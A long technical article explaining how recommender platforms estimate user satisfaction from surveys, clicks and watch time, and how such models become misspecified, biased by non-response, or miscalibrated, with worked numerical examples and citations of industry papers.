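# Detecting and measuring misspecification in learned models of user satisfaction

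## What a satisfaction model predicts and when it is misspecified

Recommender systems, search engines and chat assistants choose what to show people partly by estimating how much it will satisfy them. Satisfaction here means how good a user judges an experience to have been. Nobody observes this judgement directly, so platforms infer it from survey answers and behaviour such as clicks, watch time and likes. A satisfaction model is a learned function that makes this inference. It takes a user, an item and a context, and estimates how satisfied the user is, or would be, with the item in that context.

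Platforms relied on cruder signals before they adopted such models. In its account of its recommendation system, YouTube says it treated clicks as a sign of satisfaction until 2011, when it noticed that people often did not watch the videos they clicked on. It added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time was also flawed, because people stay up late watching videos they later regret. So YouTube began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and trained a model to predict how everyone else would answer.

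### What goes in, what comes out, and where the score goes

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues) describes a model of this kind on a large commercial platform. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, turns the user's history into a list of numbers. The model also takes in the time of day, the type of device and lists of numbers that represent the item, and it predicts the probability that the user would give the item four or five stars. Based on user studies, the team counted four and five stars as satisfying and anything lower as unsatisfying, so a lukewarm three-star rating gets the same label as a one-star rating.

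Facebook's model for short videos uses different inputs. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a small layer on top of the main ranking model. The layer uses the main model's predictions of what the user will do as features, and Meta trains it on answers to a one-question survey, again reduced to yes or no.

The estimate rarely decides the ranking alone. As Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as Remedy*, describe the usual design for short video, a first stage predicts several kinds of behaviour for each candidate (a click, a like, the watch time) and a second stage merges the predictions into one number. In the simplest version the second stage is a weighted sum, and the satisfaction estimate $\hat s$ is one more term in it:

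$$\text{score} = w_1\,\hat p_{\text{click}} + w_2\,\hat p_{\text{like}} + w_3\,\hat s$$

The harm from an error in a satisfaction estimate depends on how much weight the estimate gets. Meta modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest and moves those with low predicted interest down. Christakopoulou and colleagues instead multiplied engagement (what users do with an item, such as watching or sharing it) by the satisfaction estimate, and used the product as the reward for training a separate network to nominate videos. Plain multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement. Setting the reward to zero whenever the estimated probability of satisfaction fell below 0.75 worked better. An error of a few points does little harm when the estimate only provides a modest boost, but near a cut-off like this one it can eliminate an item's reward.

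### Tutorials and cliffhangers

A hypothetical platform with two kinds of video illustrates the central problem. Viewers finish tutorials 50% of the time, because many leave once they have learned what they came for, and 70% of viewers are satisfied. Viewers finish cliffhanger videos, which withhold the ending until the last seconds, 80% of the time, but only 40% are satisfied.

| | Finished | Satisfied |
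|---|---|---|
| Tutorials | 50% | 70% |
| Cliffhangers | 80% | 40% |

A model that equates completion with satisfaction predicts satisfaction of 0.8 for cliffhangers and 0.5 for tutorials, so it ranks cliffhangers higher even though tutorials satisfy more people. For every hundred views that go to cliffhangers instead of tutorials, thirty fewer people are satisfied, a loss that decision theorists call regret.

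More data of the same kind will not correct the misspecification, because it adds more wrong labels. Shao and colleagues define the ideal training label for a pair of videos as 1 if the user's true satisfaction with the first exceeds that with the second, and 0 otherwise. The available label compares the two videos on a predicted behaviour, such as completion. If a user is more satisfied with a tutorial but is predicted to be more likely to finish the cliffhanger it is paired with, the ideal label is 1 and the completion label is 0.

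On real platforms, completion probably tracks satisfaction better than this on average. When Christakopoulou and colleagues examined more than two million interactions that came with a survey answer, the median share of an item that users completed rose with the rating they gave. But completion varied widely within each rating, and satisfaction varied considerably among interactions with the same level of completion. Completion is therefore some evidence of satisfaction, and a platform that uses it will often be right. The reversal is a risk when satisfaction affects completion differently for two kinds of item, and a platform-wide average can hide that difference.

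### The response model, and what it means for it to be wrong

Equating completion with satisfaction involves an assumption about people: that satisfied viewers finish, dissatisfied viewers leave, and this holds for every kind of video. An assumption of this sort is a response model, the rule by which satisfaction produces the behaviour that the platform records. Let $s$ be satisfaction (1 for satisfied, 0 for not), $y$ the observed signal, and $\theta$ the parameters that training can adjust. The response model is then $p(y \mid s, \theta)$. Write $x$ for the user, item and context together, and the behaviour that the whole model predicts is

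$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{s} p(y \mid s, \theta)\; p(s \mid x, \theta)$$

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) build a model of this kind for Twitter in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. They treat whether a user values a post as a hidden yes-or-no variable, and aim to compute the probability of a yes given everything the user did. The result depends on the response model, because a reply raises that probability only to the extent that people reply more to posts they value. As the paper points out, people also reply because they are angry.

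The model family is the set of models that training can choose from by setting $\theta$. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) gives the textbook definition that a model is well specified if some parameter value yields the true distribution, and misspecified otherwise. Training a misspecified model still produces a parameter value, which with enough data converges to the pseudo-true parameter, the setting that comes closest to the data.

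The invented platform shows what "no parameter value" amounts to. Suppose the response model has two parameters, the same for all videos: $a$ is the chance that a satisfied viewer finishes, and $b$ the chance that a dissatisfied one does. To reproduce the true figures, they would have to satisfy

$$0.7a + 0.3b = 0.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4a + 0.6b = 0.8$$

The only solution is $a = 0.2$, $b = 1.2$, and a probability cannot be 1.2. No version of the rule fits, not even one that counts finishing as a bad sign, so the family is misspecified.

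The contradiction is visible only with the satisfaction figures, 70% and 40%. A platform that runs no surveys has only the finishing rates, and the setting $a = 1$, $b = 0$ fits these perfectly if we suppose that tutorials satisfy 50% of viewers and cliffhangers 80%. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (Andrews, Chen and Tecchio, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of misspecification. A model is statistically misspecified if it cannot reproduce the distribution of the observed data, and econometrically misspecified if it gets the relation between the data and the quantity of interest wrong. Statistical misspecification implies the econometric kind, but a model can fit every observation and still be wrong about the quantity of interest. For satisfaction models the second kind is more worrying, since a good fit to clicks and watch time cannot rule it out.

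Allowing separate values of $a$ and $b$ for tutorials and cliffhangers gives a wider family that contains the truth, but this family can also fit the finishing rates perfectly for any satisfaction figures. For example, if half of all tutorial viewers and 80% of all cliffhanger viewers finish whether or not they are satisfied, completion carries no information about satisfaction. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) state more generally that if an analyst places no limits on how the model can be wrong, every value of the quantity of interest is compatible with every possible dataset. A platform that drops a false assumption about its users therefore has to replace it with something else, such as survey answers or a signal whose meaning it is prepared to take as known.

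### Errors with other causes

A satisfaction estimate can be wrong even when the model family is correctly specified. Different causes of error need different fixes, so distinguishing them is useful.

A satisfaction estimate may be wrong only because the platform has too little data. If ten viewers of a new tutorial answer a survey, the share who report satisfaction has a standard error of about 14 percentage points around the true 70%. With a thousand answers, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points. More data also makes a misspecified model's estimate more precise, but the estimate converges to the wrong value. For tutorials, the completion model's estimate would converge to 50%.

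Poor calibration is a separate problem from misspecification, though it can be a symptom of it. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of users are satisfied in the cases to which it assigns 70%. Most of the survey answers Christakopoulou and colleagues collected were favourable, so they gave unfavourable answers three or five times the weight in training to keep the model from predicting satisfaction for everything. This weighting distorted the predicted probabilities. On the invented platform, a weight of three would turn 70% into 44% and 40% into 18%. The order stays the same, and because the weight is known, simple arithmetic recovers the original figures. The team made a correction of this kind after training. Good calibration does not rule out misspecification. If half the views go to each kind of video, a model that assigns 55% to every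 video is perfectly calibrated overall but useless for ranking.

Users may also change. Suppose a school district puts the hypothetical platform on its classroom tablets, and satisfaction with tutorials drops to 50% because half the viewers now haven't chosen to watch. The old model was right about the old viewers, and retraining it on current data fixes it without changing the model family. In practice, a change in users is harder to separate from misspecification. A model family that omits a relevant fact about users, such as whether they chose the video, can predict well for years while the mix of users stays constant, then fail when the mix changes.

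Lastly, the data may not determine the parameters even when the family is correct. Imagine a different platform with the same finishing rates, on which one rule holds for all videos. If satisfied viewers always finish and dissatisfied ones never do, the satisfaction rates are 50% and 80%. If satisfied viewers always finish but dissatisfied ones finish 40% of the time, the rates are about 17% and 67%. Both settings predict the same completions. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a study of how to infer preferences from behaviour, Skalse and Abate (2023) call this the ambiguity of a behavioural model, meaning the differences in preference that no amount of observed behaviour can reveal. Here the ambiguity does not affect the ranking, since cliffhangers come first either way. It would matter to a platform with a 70% satisfaction cut-off, which cliffhangers would meet under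 the first setting but not the second.

### A wrong target

All of this assumes a model built to estimate satisfaction. Many systems predict watch time and call the result satisfaction, which is a different mistake from using the wrong response model. Such a system may be well specified and calibrated as a predictor of watch time, but it has no response model to correct because it has no separate variable for satisfaction. On the invented platform, either mistake puts cliffhangers first. Engineers can fix the second mistake only by changing what the model predicts, since higher accuracy on held-out watch time doesn't show that it estimates satisfaction any better. If the response model is wrong, they can keep satisfaction as the target and correct the assumed link between satisfaction and behaviour.

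Surveys give some idea of the size of the gap. When Meta compared its earlier rules for inferring users' interests with survey answers, the rules had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that viewers confirmed fewer than half of the videos marked as matches. The survey-trained model reached 63.2%, a clear improvement, but more than a third of the videos it marked as matches were still wrong.

Models trained on surveys can also have the wrong target. The survey question is "To what extent does this video match your interests?", but the company describes the output as the probability that the user is satisfied with the video. These are similar, but a fishing video can match an angler's interests and still bore him. A platform may also want more than satisfaction, even if satisfaction is measured perfectly. YouTube gives the example of videos claiming that the Earth is flat, which it does not want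 to recommend even though some viewers report being very satisfied with them.

The same structure appears outside video. *DCEO* (2026), on e-commerce search, adds the predicted score for a proxy objective to the ranking formula and assumes that the score is calibrated. That assumption ties the score to the proxy's label but does not establish that the label tracks what shoppers value. For a chat assistant trained on thumbs-up ratings, the rating is $y$, and the developer needs some assumption about how satisfaction leads users to give it. A simple rule will not fit users who press thumbs-up out of politeness or only ever press thumbs-down.

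Error can enter such a system at five points. The labels may be misleading because people who answer surveys differ from those who ignore them, or because the question doesn't measure what the platform wants to know. The response model may misrepresent how satisfaction affects behaviour. Exposure also introduces error, because the logs contain reactions only to what an earlier recommender showed users. The model's uncertainty estimates may be too low. Finally, selection adds error because a ranking puts the highest estimates at the top, and these include a disproportionate share of the estimates that are too high by chance.

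## Learning from survey answers that few users give

Surveys are the most direct source of labels for a satisfaction model, but few people answer them. On the Google platform that Christakopoulou and colleagues describe, users reply to about 2% of surveys, and only one engagement in thousands comes with a rating. Smaller services have the same problem. POPROX is an academic project that emails subscribers a personalised selection of news. Many subscribers read the headlines without clicking, so the project needs surveys to learn what they thought. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) report very low engagement with the weekly survey, even though they kept it short, in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender*.

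A platform that wants a satisfaction estimate for every item must therefore predict the answers it never got.

### Predicting the missing answers

Google's solution is an imputation network, a model that fills in missing data. It works in five steps:

1. The platform shows surveys uniformly to all users. Each survey asks for a rating of one item, sampled from what the user recently watched or read.
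2. The main network, which nominates items to recommend, learns its numbers for the user and context, $u$, and for each item, $v$, from engagement, which is plentiful.
3. A small extra network takes $u$ and $v$ for the items that users did rate, and learns to predict the probability of four or five stars, $\hat s = f_\phi(u, v)$. Training adjusts only the extra network's own parameters $\phi$. The team stops the gradient (the signal that tells each parameter which way to move) before it reaches $u$ and $v$, so a handful of survey answers can't disturb the numbers on which nominations depend.
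4. The extra network predicts an answer for every item a user has consumed, whether or not a survey asked about it.
5. The predicted answer multiplies the engagement reward, subject to the 0.75 cut-off described earlier. The main network trains on engagement alone until the extra network's predictions are good enough to use.

Sharing $u$ and $v$ lets the model use what it learned from abundant engagement data to predict the sparse survey answers. But because the gradient is stopped, the extra network can use only the distinctions that engagement training put into those numbers. If two videos attract the same engagement from the same people but leave them differently satisfied, their numbers may be nearly identical, and then no setting of $\phi$ can separate them.

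The team tested the system for over a month against a version trained on engagement alone. Five-star answers rose 0.48%, and one- and two-star answers fell 1.89%. Because answers are rare, the team relied mainly on a second model that predicts a survey answer for every interaction. This model uses different features and a different architecture. By its predictions, satisfying engagement rose 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell 0.93%. Both changes were statistically significant.

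The paper calls the second model's scores "ground truth", but they are also predictions of survey answers. If the second model learned from the same few respondents, its scores reflect whatever is unusual about them. The team also found that training the imputation network with one loss function gave better live results than another, and suspected this was because the better one resembled the loss behind the metric. Part of the measured gain may therefore reflect similarity between the two models. The changes in likes (up 0.53%), dislikes (down 1.11%) and dismissals (down 3.03%) are more reassuring, since the imputation network used none of these as features or labels.

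Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, gets even fewer answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He et al., 2026) reports that about 0.5% of video views include a questionnaire and that users tap on fewer than 2% of those, which gives less than one answer per 10,000 views. Users see the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the screen and can choose Satisfied, Dissatisfied or Uncertain.

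Their method, EASQ, trains the ranking model on the answers as they arrive, without first building a separate reward. The danger is that behavioural data will drown out the answers, so EASQ gives the answers their own parameters. It uses low-rank adaptation, which adds a small correction $BA$ to a large weight matrix $W_0$. For an input $x$, the ranking task and the satisfaction task both see the sum

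$$W_0x + BAx$$

but the ranking task can adjust only $W_0$, and the satisfaction task only $B$ and $A$. The satisfaction branch learns to score videos that users marked as satisfying above those they did not.

A further loss then trains the ranking model on these preferences. It adapts direct preference optimisation, a technique for training language models on pairs of better and worse responses. For each pair of videos, the loss pushes the ranking model to score the preferred one further above the other, and pushes harder while the gap between their scores is smaller than the gap in the satisfaction branch's scores. Live ranking uses only the main score, so there is no separate satisfaction estimate to adjust, and the survey answers have already shaped the ranking model's weights. This makes errors harder to correct in EASQ than in Google's design, where engineers can recalibrate the satisfaction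 estimate or move the cut-off.

Kuaishou tested EASQ for seven days in two parts of its service, and the survey results resemble Google's in size.

| Change against the existing system | Google | Kuaishou (two settings) |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable answers | +0.48% (five stars) | +0.93%, +0.53% |
| Unfavourable answers | −1.89% (one or two stars) | −0.65%, −1.13% |
| Likes | +0.53% | +0.50%, +0.24% |

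Watch time on Kuaishou also rose, by 0.56% and 0.46%. These tests therefore showed no tradeoff between satisfaction and engagement, at least among the people who answered.

### Who replies

Google shows its surveys uniformly, and Meta randomises its survey for Facebook Reels, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Random sampling makes the people who see a survey representative, but those who reply can still differ from those who don't, which causes non-response bias.

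Suppose 10,000 people see a survey and 60% of them are satisfied. Satisfied people reply 3% of the time and dissatisfied people 1% of the time. The platform receives 180 answers from the 6,000 satisfied people and 40 from the 4,000 dissatisfied ones, so the survey shows 82% satisfaction (180 of 220). Surveying a million people at the same reply rates would reduce the random error, but the estimate would stay near 82%.

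The size of the error depends on one number that the platform cannot see, the ratio $\rho$ of the two reply rates. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{true odds of satisfaction} = \frac{\text{odds among respondents}}{\rho}$$

The respondents' odds here are 180 to 40, or 4.5. The same survey result is compatible with very different truths:

| Satisfied users' reply rate, relative to dissatisfied users' | True satisfaction |
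|---|---|
| Half as high | 90% |
| Equal | 82% |
| Twice as high | 69% |
| Three times as high | 60% |
| Five times as high | 47% |

Even the direction of the error is uncertain, since angry people may be more likely to reply than contented ones. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) cites evidence that people with very good or very bad experiences leave reviews more often than those in between. It also notes that when replying depends on the rating itself, the observed data generally cannot determine the average rating. In the example, the 9,780 people who didn't reply could all be dissatisfied or all satisfied, so without further assumptions the true satisfaction rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 99.6%.

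Ranking is less fragile than this range suggests. If $\rho$ is the same for every kind of item, it multiplies all the odds by the same factor and doesn't change their order. Take the tutorials and cliffhangers of the earlier example, which satisfy 70% and 40% of viewers. If satisfied viewers of both are three times as likely to reply as dissatisfied ones, surveys show about 88% and 67%, and tutorials still come first. For cliffhangers to overtake them, $\rho$ would have to be more than 3.5 times as high for cliffhangers as for tutorials. Many pairs of videos are much closer than these two, and a smaller difference in $\rho$ would reverse their order. Even a constant $\rho$ can cause errors when items are compared with a cut-off, since tutorials in this example would clear a 75% threshold although they satisfy only 70% of viewers.

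Experiments that count survey answers have a related weakness, because a new recommender can change who replies. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) proposes a way to adjust for such differences between the two arms of a test. At Kuaishou, Li and colleagues report gains in satisfaction along with a 1.6% to 1.7% rise in Q-rate, which seems to be the share of questionnaires that drew a positive or negative answer. On the example platform, a 1.6% rise in replies that came entirely from satisfied users would cut the dissatisfied share of answers by about 1.6% without making anyone happier. That is larger than the cuts Kuaishou reports, which are 0.65% and 1.13%. Nothing indicates that the extra replies came only from satisfied users, but with effects this small, it is important to check who answered in each arm.

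### Weighting the answers

The standard correction is inverse propensity weighting. A user's response propensity is the probability that they answer a survey they see. If a group of users answers 1% of the time, each answer represents a hundred users in that group, so the method counts it a hundred times.

Let $r$ be 1 if a person answers and 0 if not, with $s$ for satisfaction and $x$ for the features the platform knows, as before. The propensity is $e(x) = P(r=1 \mid x)$, and the weighted estimate of satisfaction among $N$ people who saw the survey is

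$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{r_i\,s_i}{e(x_i)}$$

Among people with features $x$, the expected value of each term is

$$\frac{P(r=1,\, s=1 \mid x)}{e(x)}$$

If satisfied and dissatisfied people with the same features are equally likely to answer, the numerator equals $e(x)\,P(s=1 \mid x)$. The propensity cancels, leaving $P(s=1 \mid x)$, and averaging over all features gives the true rate.

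Suppose half of all users are regulars and half are newcomers. Regulars are 80% satisfied and 3% of them answer the survey, while newcomers are 40% satisfied and 1% of them answer. Within each group, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to answer. True satisfaction is 60%, but the raw survey result is 70% because most answers come from regulars. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its group's response rate corrects this. With 10,000 people in each group, the regulars' 240 favourable answers become 8,000 and the newcomers' 40 become 4,000, which gives 12,000 satisfied people out of 20,000, or 60%.

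If the features do not reveal who is dissatisfied in the survey that showed 82%, the platform can see only that 2.2% of people reply, so it gives every answer the same weight of about 45. The 180 favourable answers then count as 8,182 out of 10,000, and the estimate stays at 82%. Weights of 33 for satisfied people and 100 for dissatisfied ones would recover 60%, but to assign them for the whole audience, the platform would need to know how satisfaction affects replying, which it cannot learn from the survey.

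Whatever makes people reply, the fraction above equals $P(s=1 \mid r=1, x)$, the satisfaction rate among respondents with those features. Weighting can therefore rebalance between kinds of user, but it cannot correct the answers within a kind if the respondents are unlike the rest. The model of response propensity would not look faulty either, since in the example it correctly predicts a 2.2% reply rate.

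*PUID* (2026) addresses the same difficulty in recommender data more widely. It explains that when something unobserved affects both a rating and the chance of seeing that rating, propensities estimated from observed features differ from the true ones. It also describes an alternative family of methods that optimise for the worst case, looking for a model that performs acceptably even if the weights are wrong. These methods protect against a range of errors but don't reveal which one occurred.

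Weighting may not change the result when a platform uses it to train a satisfaction model rather than to compute an average. The model already takes $x$ as input, so if its family is wide enough to fit every kind of user, weighted and unweighted training converge to the same prediction, $P(s=1 \mid r=1, x)$, with enough data. The weights change the result only when the model is too limited to fit everyone, in which case they move the pseudo-true parameter towards a better fit for people who seldom reply. This is useful because it helps compensate for the model's misspecification, but it does not make the respondents representative.

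The method also requires every propensity to be above zero, because no weight can make up for the missing answers of people who had no chance to respond. *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching* (2025) states this condition alongside the need for correct propensities. Very small propensities are a problem too. An answer from someone with a 0.1% propensity counts a thousand times, thirty times as much as one from someone with a 3% propensity, so a single careless tap can change the result. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) names this added variance and the difficulty of estimating propensities as the main weaknesses of the approach.

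### Corrections at Google and TikTok

An earlier Google paper, *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020), applied this method to satisfaction surveys. It found that response rates rise with ratings, which is evidence of bias, though the kind of bias is less clear. People who ignore a survey leave no rating, so the comparison has to be between groups, and the scores, which run from roughly 3.75 to 4.75, look like averages. Groups with higher ratings would reply more if regular users were both happier and more willing to respond than newcomers, which weighting can correct. The same pattern would appear if individual users replied more when they were pleased, which weighting can correct only to the extent that the features predict how pleased they are.

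The team's model has two tasks that use the same input numbers. One predicts the rating and learns from answered surveys. The other predicts whether the user will answer and learns from all the surveys that users saw. The first task weights each answer by the inverse of the predicted probability that the user would answer. Only about 2% of surveys get a reply, so the team discarded enough unanswered ones to make the two outcomes equally common, then rescaled the predictions to match the real response rate. The model trained faster and predicted replies better this way than with the raw data.

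They also limited the weights to the range between the inverses of the 25th and 75th percentiles of predicted response rate, so about half the weights are at one limit or the other. People with very low predicted response rates get less weight than the theory requires, and the team accepted the remaining bias in return for stability.

The correction reduced prediction error where response propensity was low and did not increase it where propensity was high. In a live test, unsatisfying engagement fell overall and in almost every group of users. It fell most among those who answer fewer than 0.84% of surveys and rose slightly among the most responsive users. This pattern is consistent with the old model having predicted poorly for people who seldom reply. However, the offline errors were measured only on surveys that users answered.

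TikTok took a similar approach in a model designed to reduce bad experiences. *USM* (Yu, Wen et al., 2024) describes a satisfaction survey with three options, "I like it", "Neither like nor dislike it" and "I don't like it", and another survey that asks whether a video is inappropriate. The satisfaction part of the model predicts "I don't like it" and treats the other two answers as the negative class. A second model predicts whether the user will submit an answer, and the training data is weighted by the inverse of its predictions. One of the second model's most important features is how many surveys the user has answered before. This is a sensible predictor of who replies in general, but it gives little information about whether a particular video put someone off replying.

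The satisfaction survey results look impressive. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen dislike above a randomly chosen other answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. "Calibration error" here is the average prediction divided by the observed rate, minus one.

| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, all respondents | 0.742 | 0.766 |
| AUC, quarter least likely to reply | 0.710 | 0.855 |
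| Calibration error, all respondents | 0.062 | −0.050 |

The correction improves calibration only slightly. The uncorrected model overstated dislikes by about 6%, and the corrected one understates them by 5%. AUC among reluctant users improves much more, from 0.71 to 0.855, but these values may come from very few answers. AUC is the share of pairs ordered correctly (with ties counting half), and the two values are exactly 142 and 171 out of 200, the number of pairs that ten dislikes and twenty other answers would give. The published figures may just be rounded, but they come with no sample sizes or margins of error.

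A more basic problem is that all these scores come from users who replied. Even "the quarter least likely to reply" includes only people who answered the survey when the model expected them to ignore it. The table would look the same if dissatisfaction was the reason other users didn't reply.

The paper's mathematics also blurs the difference between being satisfied and saying so. It gives the probability that a user who sees the survey likes the video as

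$$P(\text{like} \mid \text{shown}) = P(\text{like} \mid \text{answered})\;P(\text{answered} \mid \text{shown})$$

In the worked survey, the right-hand side is 0.82 × 0.022, or 1.8%, which is the chance that the platform records a "like". The chance that the user is satisfied is 60%, because another 58.2% of people are satisfied but don't reply. If the product were used to measure satisfaction, it would fall whenever people grew tired of surveys. The mistake does not invalidate the training method, which divides by the propensity in the usual way.

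In live tests, the rate at which survey respondents called videos inappropriate fell by 3.53%. After launch, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. The drops in reports and dislikes are stronger evidence here because they don't depend on anyone answering a survey, although people who report or dislike videos are also a self-selected group.

A platform could offer a small random sample of the people who ignored a survey an incentive to answer it. More elaborate weighting cannot replace their missing answers. Higley and colleagues are considering incentives for POPROX. If 80% of such a sample replied and 60% of those were satisfied, the true satisfaction rate among the people it represents would be between 48% and 68% (plus sampling error), however different the other 20% were. Incentives might attract careless answers, but the possible error from missing answers would be far smaller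 than with a 2% response rate.

### What an answer means

Even if everyone replied, the platform would have to interpret their answers, because some people are easier to please than others. Schaffer, O'Donovan and Höllerer (2018) tested this in *Easy to Please* with 526 people recruited online. Participants first said how satisfied they would be with each of ten films picked at random. They then browsed a catalogue with a built-in recommender, chose at least five films they had not seen, and answered the same questions about their choices.

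Participants who expected to enjoy random films also tended to expect to enjoy the ones they chose, and they thought better of the recommender. The correlation between the two expectations was modest, at 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Participants also hadn't watched the films yet, so these were only predictions of enjoyment. Platforms cannot easily adjust for how easy a user is to please with data they already have, since participants' average star ratings explained less than 1% of the variation in it.

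Whether this counts as an error is debatable. Someone who gives high ratings may enjoy nearly everything and really be more satisfied, or may enjoy things no more than others do but habitually pick high numbers. The study can't distinguish these cases because it used the same kind of question for the baseline and the choices.

A user's general tendency to give high ratings mostly cancels out when ranking items for that user, but it matters when a system applies one threshold to everybody. Suppose an easy-to-please user has a 90% chance of being satisfied by a tutorial and 80% by a cliffhanger, while a harder-to-please user's chances are 60% and 40%. Both prefer tutorials. With Google's cut-off at 0.75, both kinds of video earn a reward from the first user and neither does from the second, so the nomination network gets no reward for showing the second user the better option. Some evidence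 suggests that this matters in practice. When Christakopoulou and colleagues compared sets of features offline, the user's history and context alone predicted survey answers as well as all the item features did. That could be because some users are easier to please, or because the platform already serves some users better.

Users may also answer at random, a problem that Yu and colleagues acknowledge but leave to future work. If a fifth of respondents chose between "satisfied" and "dissatisfied" by coin toss, tutorials would appear to satisfy 66% of viewers instead of 70%, and cliffhangers 42% instead of 40%. Tutorials would still rank higher, but the gap would shrink from 30 points to 24. Accidental taps distort the results more when few users respond. If they occur on 0.2% of surveys and the total response rate is 2%, they make up a tenth of all answers. Kuaishou's "Uncertain" option should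 reduce random answers from people who have no opinion, but it won't prevent accidental taps.

The timing of the question also affects what the answers mean. Kuaishou shows its questionnaire only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so that the answer reflects a real viewing experience. This is reasonable, but it excludes people who leave at once, who may be the least satisfied. If 40% of viewers leave before the question appears and only 20% of them are satisfied, while 80% of those who stay are satisfied, overall satisfaction is 56%. The questionnaire would show 80% even if everyone who saw it answered. Weighting can't correct this, because people who leave early have a response propensity of zero. A model trained on these answers estimates satisfaction among viewers who stay, but the ranking system applies it to videos that people haven't started.

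Li and colleagues check their questionnaire against users' behaviour. Users engaged with a video more than their own average when they chose "Satisfied" and less when they chose "Dissatisfied". Psychologists call this agreement between two measures of the same thing convergent validity. It is good evidence that the answers aren't mostly stray taps, which would show no such pattern. Comparing users with their own average also helps rule out the explanation that heavy users simply give more favourable answers.

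The correlation is weaker evidence that the answers measure satisfaction better than behaviour does. Kuaishou introduced the questionnaire because it considers behaviour a noisy and biased sign of satisfaction, so agreement with behaviour can't establish that the answers are more accurate. Answers to a question that people understood as "Did you watch this to the end?" would also correlate with behaviour. If answers and behaviour agreed perfectly, the questionnaire would be pointless, because the platform could infer satisfaction from behaviour alone. The answers are most valuable where they disagree with behaviour, as when a viewer finishes a cliffhanger but reports being dissatisfied. The average correlation doesn't show which to believe in those cases.

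Settling that would take a third measure, and platforms often use retention (whether people keep coming back). *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several companies had at least one survey-based model whose predictions correlated with long-term retention. Predictions based on other surveys did not, depending on the survey's wording and how the company defined retention, and the paper reports that no clear public evidence of the link was known. Kuaishou has since published a gain of about 0.04% in a seven-day retention measure, from a seven-day test. Retention is still behaviour, and people return out of habit as well as satisfaction. A more direct check would be to ask some of the same viewers again a day later, and to ask those whose answers and behaviour conflicted why they kept watching.

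## Reading satisfaction from clicks and watch time

People who ignore a survey still leave a record of what they clicked and how long they watched. To estimate satisfaction from that record, a platform needs a response model. The usual one assumes that people choose what will satisfy them most, apart from random mistakes. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) identifies this as revealed preference, the economist's assumption that choices show what people want, and argues that nearly all the models platforms build of their users rely on it.

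### Choosing with random error

The logistic choice model, also called the Boltzmann model, puts the assumption into a formula. When a screen offers $n$ items, the probability that a user chooses item $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the satisfaction that item $i$ would give the user, on a scale such as one to five stars instead of a yes or no. The exponential turns it into a positive weight, and dividing by the sum of all $n$ weights makes the probabilities add up to one. The consistency parameter $\beta$ sets how closely choices follow satisfaction. The user picks at random when $\beta = 0$ and picks the most satisfying item almost every time when $\beta$ is large.

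Suppose a reader would give four stars to an investigative article and three to a piece of celebrity gossip. Offered both, the reader picks the article 50% of the time if $\beta$ is 0, 73% if it is 1 and 95% if it is 3. When there are only two options, statisticians call the formula the Bradley-Terry model. Developers of language models often use it to infer what people want (Shirali, 2025, *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*).

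As long as $\beta$ is positive, the more satisfying of two items gets more of the clicks, so with enough data the model will rank them correctly, however noisy the individual choices are. But a consistent bias away from satisfaction can make the ranking wrong. If the reader picks the gossip 60% of the time because its headline withholds a name, the model puts gossip ahead by $\ln(0.6/0.4)/\beta$, or 0.41 stars when $\beta$ is 1. Gossip stays ahead for any positive $\beta$, however many clicks the platform collects.

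Even when the model is right, choices alone don't show how satisfied readers are in absolute terms. The probabilities depend only on differences in satisfaction, so a reader choosing between four stars and three behaves exactly like one choosing between two stars and one. A platform can therefore use choices to rank items, but not to judge which items meet a cut-off, unless one of the options (such as leaving) has a known value. The model also multiplies the differences by $\beta$. Doubling $\beta$ and halving every difference leaves the probabilities unchanged, so analysts often fix $\beta$ by convention, although an inferred $\beta$ can help to detect a bad fit.

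The corresponding assumption for watch time is that people spend longer on what they value more. Shirali calls preferences consistent when the length of engagement is proportional to the user's true reward. If that holds, a platform that maximises engagement also serves its users.

### The same behaviour with different ratings

In the surveyed interactions mentioned earlier, Christakopoulou and colleagues found that ratings varied widely among people who had completed the same share of an item, and they cite 95% confidence intervals as evidence. With more than two million interactions, confidence intervals for the average rating at each level of completion would be very narrow, so the intervals they cite presumably describe the spread of individual ratings.

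The usual assumption allows for mistakes, so a wide spread does not refute it. The errors average out if people finish disliked items at random, but not if finishing means different things for different kinds of item, as with the cliffhangers.

One of the team's offline tests bears on that possibility. A satisfaction model trained only on the number of seconds a user had spent on an item predicted the survey answer less well than one trained only on the item's identity. But adding the seconds to a model that already included the item and its creator improved the predictions considerably. Time spent is therefore informative, and more useful when combined with what the user spent it on. This would be expected if the response model differed between items, but it isn't proof, because a model can also infer an item's length from its identity, and two minutes means something different for a three-minute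 video than for an hour-long one.

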